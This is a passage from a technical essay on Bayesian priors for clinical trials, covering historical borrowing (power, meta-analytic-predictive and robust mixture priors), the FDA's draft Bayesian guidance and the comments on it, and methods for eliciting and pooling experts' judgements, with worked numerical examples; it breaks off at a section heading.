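The difficulty is choosing δ, since few people have an opinion about what fraction of a patient a historical patient is worth. One way to choose it is to ask how much true response rates vary between trials. Let the historical estimate on the log-odds scale have standard error s₀, and let τ be the standard deviation of the trials' true log-odds. Two trials' true values then differ with variance 2τ², so the history predicts the new trial's true value with variance s₀² + 2τ². In the normal case the power prior has variance s₀²/δ, and the two are equal when

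δ = s₀² / (s₀² + 2τ²)

For 30 responders among 100, s₀ is 0.22, so a δ of 0.3 corresponds to a τ of 0.24. If the typical trial has a response rate of 0.30, this τ implies that about 95% of trials have rates between 0.21 and 0.40, a range that a doctor can judge for plausibility.

### Meta-analytic-predictive priors

When there are several earlier trials, their results provide some evidence about τ. A meta-analytic-predictive prior treats the new trial as one more group in a hierarchical model. The analyst fits the model to the earlier trials and uses its prediction for the next trial's true value as the prior. For a given τ, with a flat prior on the common mean, the prediction is

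θ_new ~ N(μ̂, V + τ²), where V = 1 / Σⱼ 1/(sⱼ² + τ²)

Here μ̂ is the average of the earlier estimates, weighted by 1/(sⱼ² + τ²). V is the uncertainty about the common mean, and τ² allows for the new trial's departure from that mean. The full prior averages this distribution over the posterior for τ.

The three invented trials have log-odds of −1.39, −0.92 and −0.41, with standard errors of 0.46, 0.37 and 0.35. With a half-normal prior of scale 0.5 on τ, the posterior median for τ is 0.30. The resulting prior for the new trial is centred on a response rate of 0.30, with a 95% interval from 0.12 to 0.57. Treating the 100 patients as a single trial of the same population would have given an interval from 0.22 to 0.40. Adding the new data gives an estimate of about 0.39, close to the result from the power prior with δ = 0.3, but here the discount depends partly on the variation among the earlier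 trials.

Adding historical trials reduces V but not τ². On the log-odds scale, one patient with a response rate near 0.30 contributes a precision of about 0.30 × 0.70 = 0.21. Any number of earlier trials can therefore provide no more information than 1/(0.21τ²) patients, which is 76 if τ is 0.25 and 19 if τ is 0.5. With three trials, the prior on τ also matters a lot, as it did for the eight schools.

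*bayprior* (Penn, 2026) presents software that builds such priors and documents them for regulators. In Penn's example, three historical trials give a normal prior on the log-odds with mean −0.86 and standard deviation 0.33, which corresponds to a response rate of 0.30 with an interval from 0.18 to 0.45. The exact prior has heavier tails than a normal distribution because τ might be large. Heavier tails reduce the prior's influence when the new data disagree with the historical data.

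### Robust mixtures

Schmidli and colleagues proposed stronger protection in *Robust meta-analytic-predictive priors in clinical trials with historical control information* (2014). They mix the historical prior with a vague one:

p(θ) = w · p_hist(θ) + (1 − w) · p_vague(θ)

The weight w is the probability, before the trial, that the history applies. Bayes' theorem updates it along with everything else. If m_hist and m_vague are the probabilities of the new result under the two components' prior predictive distributions, the new weight is

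w′ = w · m_hist / (w · m_hist + (1 − w) · m_vague)

Suppose the historical component is Beta(31, 71), which uses all 100 historical patients, and has a weight of 0.8. The vague component is flat, so it gives each count of responders from 0 to 40 a probability of 1/41. The historical component gives 12 responders a probability of 0.116, 18 responders 0.027 and 24 responders 0.0005.

| Responders among 40 | Observed rate | Weight on history after the trial | Posterior mean, mixture | Posterior mean, history at full weight |
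|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 18 | 0.45 | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| 21 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.37 |
| 24 | 0.60 | 0.08 | 0.58 | 0.39 |

The actual result, 18 responders, hardly changes the weight, because it is about equally probable under both components. With 24 responders, the history has little influence under the mixture, while an analyst who had committed to counting it in full would report 0.39 after observing 0.60. The FDA calls the power prior with a fixed δ static discounting, because it borrows the same amount whatever the trial's result. A mixture is dynamic, because the amount it borrows depends on the result. Dynamic methods usually have smaller errors when the history is misleading, but the analyst has more settings to choose and justify.

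The vague component is one of those settings, and making it vaguer can remove the protection. If the analyst replaces the flat component with a normal prior on the log-odds with standard deviation 10, the weight on the history after 24 responders is 0.35 instead of 0.08. With a standard deviation of 100 it is 0.84, so the mixture keeps a history that the data contradict. Such a wide component predicts every realistic result badly, which shifts the weight to the history even when the history fits poorly. Software users should check this component too. Penn's example reports a standard deviation of 0.456 for a mixture that gives a weight of 0.8 to a prior with standard deviation 0.10. That is possible only if the vague component has a standard deviation of 1, but a distribution between 0 and 1 cannot have a standard deviation above 0.5.

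### Effective sample size

A prior's effective sample size is the number of observations that would carry as much information as the prior. For a Beta(a, b) prior, it is usually a + b (Ji, 2026, *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials*). The power prior above has an effective sample size of 2 + 100δ, or 32 patients when δ is 0.3. Combined with data from a trial of 40 patients, that prior supplies 32/72, or 44%, of the total information.

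Other priors have to be converted to an equivalent number of patients, and the conversion methods disagree. Dividing the meta-analytic-predictive prior's precision by the 0.21 that each patient contributes gives 16 patients. Another method, which uses the curvature of the log density at the prior's peak, gives about 50 because the prior has a sharp peak and long tails. Neither number is wrong, so a company could make its borrowing look modest by reporting 16.

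The effective sample size of a dynamic prior also changes with the data. Before the trial, the 80:20 mixture has the same mean and variance as a beta distribution worth 8 patients. Applying the same matching after the trial and subtracting the 40 real patients gives a prior worth 87 patients if 12 respond, 16 if 18 respond, and minus 12 if 24 respond. The last value is negative because the analyst is now unsure whether to believe the historical data and ends up less certain than the trial alone would suggest. The FDA asks for the effective sample size over the whole plausible range of outcomes, along with its mean and maximum. The choice of method therefore matters, and the American Association for Cancer Research asked in its comments on the draft (AACR, 2026) which one to use for robust mixtures.

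### A prior from 23,551 trials

When no earlier study is close enough to borrow from directly, the analyst still knows that most treatments in medical trials have modest effects. Van Zwet, Schwab and Senn (2021) turned this knowledge into a prior in *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage*. They collected 23,551 estimates and standard errors for the main outcomes of randomised trials in the Cochrane database, a large collection of systematic reviews.

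They worked with the signal-to-noise ratio, which is a trial's true effect divided by its standard error. The estimate divided by its standard error, or z-value, equals this ratio plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. Removing that noise from the spread of the observed z-values reveals how the true ratios vary. The result is a mixture of four normal distributions, all centred at zero:

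| Share of trials | Standard deviation of the signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|
| 32% | 0.61 |
| 31% | 1.42 |
| 30% | 2.16 |
| 7% | 5.64 |

Under this distribution, the median trial has a 13% chance of reaching significance given its true effect. Van Zwet and colleagues estimate that a result just significant at the 0.05 level overstates the true effect by a factor of about 1.7.

Suppose a randomised trial finds that a drug raises the response rate by 10 percentage points, with a standard error of 5. Under this prior, the posterior mean is 6.4 points and the probability that the drug helps is 93%, compared with 98% under a flat prior. If the estimate had been 20 points with the same standard error, the posterior mean would have been about 16, because a strong result is more likely to come from one of the prior's wider components.

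It is hard to argue that the choice of trials biases this prior, because nobody chose them with a particular drug in mind. However, the prior describes the effect relative to the standard error, so quadrupling the number of patients halves the width of the prior for the same drug. That is reasonable if researchers recruit more patients when they expect smaller effects, but not if one team just had more money. The Cochrane trials also cover every field of medicine, so an analyst who knows that a class of drugs has usually failed or usually worked should prefer a prior based on that class's record.

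### What the FDA's draft asks for

The FDA published its draft to meet a commitment in the law under which drug companies pay fees for reviews. The draft covers trials meant to show that a drug is safe and effective, and it is not binding on companies or the agency. Public comments were due by 13 March 2026. The draft was still not final in October, when Penn designed a compliance checklist around it.

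The FDA had accepted borrowing data before. In 2022 it approved Rebyota, a treatment made from donated stool that prevents repeated *C. difficile* infections of the gut, after a late-stage trial whose main analysis formally included data from an earlier, smaller trial. The agency also judged adult data relevant to children in supporting analyses of two diabetes drugs, empagliflozin and linagliptin, because the disease works similarly in both groups, though it progresses differently.

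A company that wants to borrow must first explain why a trial without borrowing isn't feasible and why the outside information is relevant. According to the draft, companies have mostly proposed informative priors for children's medicine and rare diseases, and the agency will consider other areas "on a case-by-case basis". The trial's protocol should contain the exact prior, the data and assumptions behind it, the method of combining sources, the reason for the amount of discounting, and a measure of the prior's influence. The company must also describe what will happen if the data conflict with the prior. After the trial, it should report results for several degrees of borrowing and supply its code.

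The FDA treats discounting earlier data as necessary in most cases. Large adult trials may satisfy the usual criterion for success by themselves. If a company used them at full weight as the prior for a trial in children, the drug would pass almost regardless of how the children responded. The draft recommends widening the prior while keeping its centre near the adult result, but gives no fixed rule for how much to widen it.

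A trial is usually judged a success if the posterior probability Pr(d > a) > c, where d is the treatment effect, a is the smallest effect that counts as a benefit and c is the required certainty. For the 40-patient trial, a company might have to show a probability above 97.5% that the response rate exceeds 0.30. With a flat prior, that takes at least 18 responders, so the trial just succeeds, but it takes at least 23 if the historical data (30 responders in 100 patients) are given full weight.

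To plan a trial, the company needs priors for two purposes. It will combine the analysis prior with the real data, and must fix that prior in advance. A design prior describes what the true effect might be, and planners draw from it to simulate trials. With a flat analysis prior, the 40-patient trial has a 56% chance of success if the design prior fixes the rate at 0.45. If the design prior is Beta(7.6, 14.1), the chance of success, called the Bayesian power, is 24%. In about 99% of those successes, the true rate would exceed 0.30. But if half of such drugs had a rate of 0.30 and half had 0.45, about 5% of successes would be false. For this reason, the FDA wants companies to try several design priors, including pessimistic ones.

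### Borrowing and the type I error rate

In a conventional trial, the company must limit the type I error rate, the chance of declaring success when the drug has no advantage. The usual limit is 2.5% for a one-sided test. The draft keeps this approach for some Bayesian designs, such as those with noninformative priors. A company that borrows from earlier studies can use other criteria if the agency agrees.

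Suppose instead the historical data had been favourable, with 45 responders among 100 patients. The table shows the results of applying the 97.5% criterion with different amounts of borrowing.

| Analysis prior | Responders needed among 40 | Chance of success if the rate is 0.30 | Chance of success if the rate is 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 18 | 3% | 56% |
| Mixture, 0.8 on the history | 14 | 30% | 92% |
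| History at full weight | 8 | 94% | over 99% |

Some statisticians have proposed measuring how much a prior borrows from earlier studies by the rise in the type I error rate. The FDA advises against this in its draft guidance. It argues that a company that borrows has already assumed the earlier studies are relevant, so it makes little sense to judge the prior by what would happen if there were no effect. Here, based on the earlier studies alone, the probability that the response rate is 0.30 or less is below one in a thousand. The FDA also notes that dynamic methods borrow less when the results are close to no effect, so a single error rate doesn't fully describe them.

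A company could bring the error rate back to 3% by requiring a higher posterior probability. But with any beta prior, that probability rises with the number of responders, so the rule would again require 18 responders and the historical data would no longer affect the decision. A regulator therefore can't let this kind of borrowing help a drug pass without accepting a higher error rate.

Still, a trial that can succeed with 8 responders among 40 patients, a rate of 20%, should worry anyone who doubts the history. Reviewers need to know the type I error rate because it shows what happens if the history is wrong. The draft still covers this in another form, by instructing companies to simulate conflicts between the prior and the data, "including no effect in the target population".

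### Responses to the draft

Several statisticians welcomed the change. Frank Harrell, a biostatistician who advises the FDA, wrote in *Implications of the Draft FDA Bayesian Guidance* (2026) that the agency had proposed purely Bayesian measures of a trial's performance for the first time. Gelman, van Zwet and Więcek, in *FDA Draft Guidance for the Use of Bayesian Methods in Clinical Trials*, agreed that the type I error rate loses its meaning when prior information already contradicts the assumption of no effect. They also saw a danger that companies will choose favourable priors. To guard against this, they recommended that the prior be clearly stated, that readers be able to assess its influence, and that the company and the agency agree on the criteria for success in advance.

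Sander Greenland, an epidemiologist and statistician who once taught Bayesian methods at the FDA, doubts that this will be enough. In *Why the FDA Is Embracing Old Math for New Drugs* (Talpos, 2026), he says he has reviewed studies whose "weakly informative" priors pushed the results heavily towards one outcome. The term has no standard definition, and he says the agency has a record of making exceptions to its guidelines. An FDA spokeswoman replied that the agency's review is the main safeguard. John Scott, a senior FDA official, acknowledged to Talpos that two scientists in the same field could disagree about how to use prior information, and that different divisions might answer similar questions differently. Greenland's objection seems strongest on this point, because a written prior protects the public only if a reviewer is willing to reject it.

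Drug companies mostly complained that the FDA's draft guidance is too narrow and too demanding. *Industry asks FDA to affirm Bayesian methods guidance applies broadly to drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that the trade group PhRMA argued the documentation rules could discourage even noninformative priors, which need little justification. Another group, BIO, wanted Bayesian trials to require no more paperwork than other trials. Both objected to the emphasis on children and rare diseases. Witold Więcek had made a similar point in January in *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials* (2026). Companies want guidance so that they can predict what the FDA will accept, and they can't predict that from a promise to decide case by case.

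Other comments asked for more caution about relevance. Al-Faruque reports that the American Academy of Pediatrics wanted the guidance to stop treating children as one group, since adult data may be much more relevant to a teenager than to a small child. Duke-Margolis (2026), a health policy institute at Duke University, asked for advice on the bias that comes with shrinkage and with data from routine care, and noted that the right amount of down-weighting can be hard to find. AACR asked for principles for choosing among the borrowing methods and for clearer expectations about setting mixture weights in advance.

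Duke-Margolis reports that China's drug regulator issued guidance on borrowing external information shortly after the FDA released its draft, and that the European Medicines Agency expects to publish a paper on Bayesian methods in 2028.

These documents offer little help when the earlier studies are few or only loosely relevant. The FDA suggests that a formal exercise with subject experts can help a company decide how much to borrow from them, provided the company consults the agency first. AACR wants the final version to explain how to run such an exercise, turn the experts' beliefs into a prior and handle disagreements between them.

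## Turning one expert's knowledge into a distribution

In elicitation, an analyst asks an expert a few careful questions about a quantity and fits a distribution to the answers. Suppose nobody had tested the drug before the 40-patient trial, but an oncologist had treated many similar patients with related drugs. She knows something about the likely response rate, although she has probably never thought of it as a distribution.

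### Preparing the interview

The British defence laboratory Dstl divides elicitation into eight stages in *The probabilistic elicitation of subjective data* (2014). Before asking the first question, the analyst completes four of them: writing down the quantities, choosing the experts, planning the session and preparing the experts for it.

The analyst needs to define each quantity precisely enough that someone could in principle observe it. "How well does the drug work?" is too vague. The analyst could instead ask, "If thousands of people who met the trial's entry criteria took the planned dose, what percentage would see their tumour shrink by at least 30% within 12 weeks?" Without those details, the oncologist might picture the patients in her own clinic, who could be sicker than those in the trial.

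The analyst then collects the relevant evidence in a short file and goes through it with the expert, because people tend to rely on the cases that come easily to mind. The file must leave out the new trial's results. It should also leave out any earlier trials the analyst plans to add separately through a power prior, or the same patients will count twice.

Experts also need practice. In *Probabilistic judgements e-learning*, O'Hagan describes medians and quartiles as difficult and unfamiliar judgements for most experts. A good practice question has an answer that the analyst can look up afterwards. In a 2011 trial session, for example, Dstl asked four analysts for the distance by road from Wembley Stadium in London to Old Trafford in Manchester. Even these analysts struggled at first to understand the questions about quartiles. O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley developed the Sheffield Elicitation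 Framework (SHELF), a widely used set of forms and software. They designed it for groups, but according to its website, it needs only trivial changes for one person.

### Quartiles, tertiles and chips

The bisection method finds the quartiles by repeatedly splitting a range into two equally likely parts. The oncologist first gives limits that she is sure contain the response rate, say 0.05 and 0.80. She then gives 0.35 as the value that the rate is equally likely to be above or below. Next, the analyst asks her to suppose that the rate is below 0.35 and to split that range in the same way. She chooses 0.28. For the range above 0.35, she chooses 0.42. As a check, the analyst asks whether she would rather bet that the rate is between 0.28 and 0.42 or outside that range. If she has a preference, at least one answer needs to change.

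Dstl recommends asking for the "most likely" value to avoid confusing the expert, but this gives the mode, not the median. The difference is small here. For a rare side effect whose rate follows a Beta(1.5, 20) distribution, though, the mode is 0.026 and the median is 0.056, so an analyst who treated the mode as the median would roughly halve the estimate.

With the tertile method, the expert divides the range into three equally likely parts. An oncologist with the same beliefs would put the boundaries at about 0.30 and 0.39. These are closer to the centre than the quartiles, so they carry even less information about extreme values.

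Some experts prefer to draw a picture. In the chips method, also called trial roulette, the analyst divides the range into bins and the expert distributes 10 to 20 chips among them. With 20 chips, each chip stands for a probability of 5%. The oncologist might put 1, 5, 8, 5 and 1 chips in the five bins from 0.10 to 0.60. If she spreads her belief evenly within each bin, this gives a mean of 0.35 and a standard deviation of 0.099. The method is quick, but she can't express a probability of 1% with 20 chips.

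Mikkola and colleagues cite an experiment with 103 judges in which asking for values at fixed probabilities, as the quartile method does, was slightly but consistently better than asking for the probabilities of fixed ranges.

### Why analysts avoid asking for a mean and variance

Two numbers, a mean and a standard deviation, would be enough to determine a beta distribution. If they are m and s,

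a = m · [m(1 − m)/s² − 1]

b = (1 − m) · [m(1 − m)/s² − 1]

With m = 0.35 and s = 0.10, the bracket is 21.75, so a is 7.6 and b is 14.1. Penn's software includes this shortcut and uses it in its main example.

But people judge these quantities badly. Dstl summarises the experiments, most of them from the 1960s. In one, the psychologist Emir Shuford briefly showed people grids of 400 red and blue squares and asked what proportion were red. In this and similar experiments, the average answer was usually within 5% of the truth. People also estimated medians and modes reasonably well, but when the numbers were highly skewed, their estimates of the mean were too close to the median. Variances were even harder to estimate. People tended to judge the spread relative to the mean, so the same spread seemed smaller to them when the numbers were larger.

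These participants could see the data, whereas an expert usually has none to look at, so the results are indirect evidence about elicitation. But people who misjudge the variance of data they can see seem unlikely to do better from memory.

### Fitting the distribution and showing it to the expert

The analyst now looks for the beta distribution whose quartiles are closest to the oncologist's answers. A common criterion is the sum of squared differences:

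S(a, b) = [Q₂₅(a, b) − 0.28]² + [Q₅₀(a, b) − 0.35]² + [Q₇₅(a, b) − 0.42]²

where Q₂₅, Q₅₀ and Q₇₅ are the quartiles of Beta(a, b). The minimum is at about Beta(7.5, 13.8). The running example, Beta(7.6, 14.1), has quartiles of 0.278, 0.346 and 0.417, which also match her answers to the nearest percentage point, so nothing she has said favours one over the other. With three answers and only two parameters, the fit will rarely be exact. Mikkola and colleagues see an advantage in asking for more than the minimum, since a compromise between slightly inconsistent answers may represent the expert better than an exact fit to two of them.

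The analyst chooses the family of distributions, and the quartiles provide little guidance. A normal distribution with standard deviation 0.104 fits all three of her answers exactly. So does a Student-t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom and scale 0.092, which has much heavier tails.

| Prior | Chance that the rate is below 0.10 | Chance that it is above 0.60 | Posterior mean after 18 of 40 respond | Posterior mean after 28 of 40 respond |
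|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(7.6, 14.1) | 0.1% | 0.9% | 0.41 | 0.58 |
| Normal | 0.8% | 0.8% | 0.42 | 0.57 |
| Student-t | 3.6% | 3.6% | 0.41 | 0.63 |

The choice makes almost no difference to the actual trial. If 28 patients had responded, the Student-t prior would have given way to the data more readily than the others. (It also gives a 1.6% chance to response rates below zero, so an analyst would have to cut it off there.)

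Feedback is the main protection against a bad choice. The analyst shows the oncologist the fitted curve and points out values she didn't give. For example, Beta(7.6, 14.1) has a 5% chance of a rate below about 0.19 and a 5% chance of one above about 0.52. The analyst can also tell her that the curve implies between 6 and 22 responders in about nine out of ten 40-patient trials. If any of this surprises her, she changes her answers and the analyst refits the curve.

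### Anchoring and overconfidence

People who start from a number tend to stay too close to it, even when they know it is irrelevant. In a 1974 experiment, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune and then asked people what percentage of the countries in the United Nations were African. The median answer was 25% when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% when it stopped at 65. An analyst should therefore not mention the response rate that the drug company hopes for. Asking for the limits before the median also helps, because the oncologist then considers extreme values before she settles on a central one. With the bisection method, she can still set both quartiles too close to her median.

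The better-documented problem is that people's distributions are too narrow. *Overconfidence in Probability Distributions* (Soll, Palley and colleagues, 2023) reports that intervals people give with 90% confidence contain the true value as little as 50% of the time. For a normal distribution, a 90% interval is 2.4 times as wide as a 50% interval. If the oncologist were this overconfident, her prior should have a standard deviation of about 0.24 instead of 0.10. It would then carry as much weight as data from about 3 patients instead of 22, and the posterior mean after the trial would be 0.44 instead of 0.41. In experiments by Soll and Klayman (2004), intervals were sometimes only 40% as wide as they should have been.

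Expertise doesn't remove overconfidence. In *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv asked information technology professionals and students at the University of California, San Diego, for interval estimates about both the technology industry and the university. On their own subject, people gave intervals that were centred closer to the truth but narrower. The two effects cancelled out, so experts and novices were about equally overconfident.

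One explanation, from Soll and colleagues, is that people know their knowledge is limited but don't know how to allow for it. In three experiments, they asked participants for distributions of everyday quantities, such as the commuting time of a randomly chosen full-time worker in Philadelphia. The answers were about as spread out as the real data. They should have been wider, because participants didn't know the real distribution and could easily have misplaced its centre.

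An interviewer could ask about the two kinds of uncertainty separately. The oncologist might think that response rates vary between drugs of this type with a standard deviation of 0.08, and that her estimate of the average rate could be off by about 0.06. If the two are independent, the prior's standard deviation is √(0.08² + 0.06²), or 0.10. If she thought only about the variation between drugs, she would give 0.08, which is too small.

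### Question formats that reduce overconfidence

People's intervals contain the truth more often when they give the lower and upper bounds in separate questions than when they give the whole interval at once. In one comparison, 80% intervals contained the truth 57% of the time with separate questions and 39% of the time with a single question. Soll and Klayman attribute this to people searching their memory again for each question.

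Experts can also choose their own level of confidence. They give realistic lower and upper limits and a best guess, then say how confident they are that the limits contain the truth. *How To Survey Confidence* quotes a study in which 80% intervals obtained this way contained the truth 68% of the time. The experts were still overconfident, but much less so than in earlier studies.

The evidence on bins is harder to interpret. In a doctoral dissertation, Haran proposed dividing the whole range of possible values into bins and asking people for the probability of each. He reports that this reduces overconfidence and sometimes eliminates it. Hu and Simmons (2022), in *Does Constructing A Belief Distribution Truly Reduce Overconfidence?*, suspected that people put some probability in every bin just because it is there, which would widen the distribution without making them less confident.

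In one of ten preregistered experiments, American football fans predicted how many points a team would score. Some then filled in eight bins, some gave a 90% interval and some did neither. All of them rated their confidence in the prediction and decided whether to bet a 20-cent bonus on being within 5 points. Across the ten experiments, filling in bins sometimes had no effect but usually made people *more* confident in their original guess. The widths of the intervals were also only weakly related to willingness to bet, which had a correlation of 0.28 with rated confidence but only −0.11 with the width of the interval from the bins and −0.05 with the width of the interval stated directly.

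Hu and Simmons measured confidence in a single guess, so their experiments don't show that distributions elicited with bins are too narrow. A prior could be well calibrated even if the expert felt too sure of its centre. But if the extra width comes from the bin layout, it depends on how many bins the analyst drew, so there is little reason to trust it.

Prompting people to consider how they could be wrong has better support, and Hu and Simmons cite several studies in which it reduced overconfidence. This suggests changing the feedback stage, where Dstl has experts explain why the quantity is unlikely to be as low as the 5th percentile or as high as the 95th, which invites them to defend their answers. It would be better to ask the oncologist to imagine that only 15% of patients had responded and explain how that could have happened.

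### Asking about parameters or about data

A response rate is easy to ask about because it is close to something doctors see. Most parameters are not. Suppose the analyst expects older patients to respond less often and uses a logistic regression:

ln(θ/(1 − θ)) = β₀ + β₁x, where x = (age − 60)/10

An oncologist can say what response rate she expects among patients of a given age, but few oncologists have an opinion about β₁, the change in the log-odds of response for each extra decade of age. Asking experts about response rates instead of coefficients is called predictive elicitation. Its best-known version for regression is the conditional means prior, which Edward Bedrick and colleagues published in 1996.

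Suppose her median is 0.45 for 50-year-olds, with quartiles of 0.38 and 0.52, and 0.25 for 70-year-olds, with quartiles of 0.20 and 0.31. On the log-odds scale, these answers are roughly normal with means of −0.20 and −1.10 and standard deviations of 0.42 and 0.43. Call the two log-odds ℓ₅₀ and ℓ₇₀. Since x is −1 at age 50 and 1 at age 70,

β₀ = (ℓ₅₀ + ℓ₇₀)/2, with mean −0.65

β₁ = (ℓ₇₀ − ℓ₅₀)/2, with mean −0.45

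If her errors at the two ages are independent, each coefficient has a standard deviation of ½√(0.42² + 0.43²), or 0.30.

This method also gives the correlation between the coefficients, which experts rarely think about. Here it is close to zero because the model measures age from 60. If the model measured age from birth, β₀ would describe a newborn, and the same answers would imply a correlation of −0.99. Separate priors for the two coefficients would leave out this correlation.

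The independence assumption is doubtful, however. If the oncologist learned that 50-year-olds did better than she expected, she would probably raise her estimate for 70-year-olds too. If the errors in her two estimates have a correlation of 0.5, the standard deviation of β₁ falls from 0.30 to 0.21.

Answers to questions about data also mix uncertainty about the parameter with chance variation in the data. The running example's prior predicts 14 responders among 40 patients, with a standard deviation of 5, or 0.124 as a proportion. An analyst who took 0.124 as the oncologist's uncertainty about the response rate would give her a prior worth 14 patients instead of 22. One solution is to ask about the average over a very large number of patients, as in the definition at the start of the interview.

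### Software that works backwards from data

For most models, no simple formula turns answers about data into a prior, so newer programs search for one by simulation. Bockting and Bürkner (2025), in *elicito*, present a Python package of this kind. The user supplies a model and a family of priors with adjustable settings λ, such as the a and b of a beta distribution. The program simulates data from a trial prior, calculates the same statistics that the expert gave, and measures the mismatch:

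L(λ) = Σₘ wₘ · Dₘ(tₘ(λ), t̂ₘ)

where t̂ₘ is the expert's answer to question m, tₘ(λ) is the simulated value, Dₘ measures the difference between them and wₘ is the weight of that question. The program then changes λ in the direction that reduces L and repeats the process. If the oncologist said that the number of responders among 40 had a median of 14 and quartiles of 10 and 17, it should settle near Beta(7.6, 14.1). The questions can also concern parameters, or a mixture of parameters and data.

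Several priors often match the expert's answers equally well. If the oncologist gave only the median of 14, Beta(3.5, 6.5) and Beta(35, 65) would both fit, although the first carries as much information as 10 patients and the second as much as 100. Bockting and Bürkner recommend running the search from several starting points and showing the expert the resulting priors. If she finds some of them implausible, the analyst needs to ask more questions.

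*PriorWeaver* (Xiao, Oulasvirta and colleagues, 2026) lets analysts express their knowledge by building an imaginary data set. A social scientist studying income might add points to a histogram of ages, then connect them to levels of education and income to create plausible people. The program draws 100 random samples of 50 people from this data set, fits the regression to each, and uses the spread of the estimated coefficients to form the prior. It then displays the incomes that the prior predicts. If some are negative, for example, the user can add or remove people to correct them.

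Xiao and colleagues tested PriorWeaver on 17 people who knew regression but had never done a Bayesian analysis. There were two tasks, predicting students' exam scores and predicting gym members' weights. Each person used PriorWeaver for one task and placed chips on the regression coefficients for the other. With the chips, 15 of the 17 struggled to express what they knew, and 10 relied mainly on trial and error. Participants rated PriorWeaver easier and clearer, and said its final priors matched their knowledge better. Some found connecting the points tedious, and others had trouble with the unfamiliar charts.

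The comparison supports asking novices about data, at least on everyday topics. But agreement with a participant's own expectations is a weak test of a prior, because an overconfident person will be satisfied with one that is too narrow. PriorWeaver also has a flaw in how it sets the prior's width. The coefficients vary between samples partly because each sample contains 50 people, a number the designers chose. Samples of 200 would make the prior about half as wide. Applied to a response rate, the same procedure would give everyone whose imaginary patients had a 35% response rate a prior with a standard deviation of √(0.35 × 0.65/50), or 0.067, however sure they were. The program treats the user's description of how much people differ as uncertainty about the average. Participants in the commuting experiments failed to combine these two kinds of uncertainty.

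### Why elicitation is still rare

Researchers have studied elicitation since the 1960s, but few analysts use it routinely. Mikkola and colleagues give technical, practical and societal reasons, which they consider about equally important. They base this explanation partly on their own experience with users of Bayesian software, and acknowledge that parts of it lack direct evidence.

Most elicitation methods work for only one type of model. Among methods that ask about data, Mikkola and colleagues found 27 tied to a particular model and one that was general. Newer software has made the most progress on this limitation. elicito can work with many kinds of model that a computer can simulate, but PriorWeaver handles only generalised linear models with continuous variables. Both still require asking the expert enough questions, and the number needed grows quickly with the number of parameters.

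Analysts also lack tools that fit into the software they already use, and testing a tool properly means recruiting busy experts for long sessions. PriorWeaver reads a model written in the programming language R, and Penn's package carries an elicited prior through to a report for regulators, but testing is still a problem. A test with seventeen novices who predict gym members' weights can show that an interface is usable, but not that it improves a specialist's prior for a drug trial.

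The societal obstacle is that no prominent case has convinced scientists, many of whom already distrust subjective priors, that a careful interview leads to better conclusions. Mikkola and colleagues suggest that models of COVID-19 policies could have provided such a case. They admit that the problem is circular, because a convincing demonstration requires good tools and few people will pay for good tools without a demonstration. The newer programs have not solved this problem. Even after a convincing demonstration, an interview would be worth the expert's time mainly when she knows a good deal and the data are few.

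## Combining several experts and scoring their judgement

Experts often disagree when there is little data. An analyst can combine their distributions with a formula, called pooling, or help them agree on one distribution. The analyst can also test the experts on questions with known answers and give more weight to those who do well.

Penn works through a version of the 40-patient trial with two experts, called Adams and Baker. Adams expects a response rate of 0.30 with a standard deviation of 0.08, which corresponds to a Beta(9.5, 22.3) prior. Baker expects 0.42 with a standard deviation of 0.10, which corresponds to a Beta(9.8, 13.5) prior.

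### Linear and logarithmic pooling

Linear pooling averages the experts' densities:

p(θ) = Σₖ wₖ · pₖ(θ)

where the weights wₖ add up to 1. If expert k has mean mₖ and standard deviation sₖ, then

mean = Σₖ wₖmₖ, variance = Σₖ wₖ(sₖ² + mₖ²) − mean²

With equal weights, Adams and Baker's pool has a mean of 0.36 and a standard deviation of 0.109. The pool is wider than either expert's prior because it includes their disagreement. The rule treats one expert's distribution as right, with wₖ as the probability that it is expert k's.

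Logarithmic pooling multiplies the densities instead, after raising each to the power of its weight:

p(θ) ∝ Πₖ pₖ(θ)^wₖ

For beta distributions this averages the parameters, which gives Beta(9.7, 17.9), with a mean of 0.35 and a standard deviation of 0.089. Its effective sample size is 27.6 patients, halfway between Adams's 31.8 and Baker's 23.4, and it would still be 27.6 even if their means were much further apart. The rule averages the experts' information instead of adding it up, which makes sense if they rely on much the same evidence.

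Logarithmic pooling has the advantage that the analyst can pool before or after the trial and get the same answer, here a posterior mean of 0.41. With linear pooling, the order matters. If the analyst pools first and 18 of 40 patients then respond, Baker's weight rises from 0.50 to 0.69, because Baker's prior made that result more probable, and the posterior mean is 0.42. If the analyst updates each expert's prior separately and then averages the posteriors, the mean is 0.41.

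But with logarithmic pooling, if one expert gives a value zero probability, its pooled probability is also zero, whatever the other experts think. Williams, Wilson and Wilson (2020) chose linear pooling partly for this reason in *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF*.

Some analysts average the experts' quantiles, which for Adams and Baker gives a mean of 0.36 and a standard deviation of about 0.09. This is easy, but the resulting distribution is often too narrow. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, report that a significance test rejected the averaged quantiles as badly calibrated in 18 of 33 real panels.

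### When pooling hides a disagreement

Suppose instead that Adams expected 0.20 and Baker 0.70, each with a standard deviation of 0.05. The logarithmic pool would have a mean of 0.48, with 95% of its probability between 0.37 and 0.60. Neither expert gave that range more than about a 3% chance. The linear pool keeps both peaks, but reporting only its mean of 0.45 and standard deviation of 0.25 would hide them.

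Experts this far apart are probably thinking of different patients, or one of them is badly wrong. The analyst should find out which before pooling. If the experts still disagree, the report should show both priors and the posterior mean from each, which would be 0.30 for Adams and 0.62 for Baker after 18 of 40 patients respond.

Penn's software checks for this with the Bhattacharyya coefficient, ∫ √(p₁(θ) · p₂(θ)) dθ, which is 1 for identical distributions and 0 for distributions that don't overlap. The coefficient is about 0.80 for the original pair and below 0.0001 for the extreme one. A high value doesn't prove the experts are right, since they may be making the same mistake. Williams and colleagues cite an analysis in which experts' errors had correlations of 0.67 or more in 93% of the elicitation studies tested.

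### The Sheffield protocol

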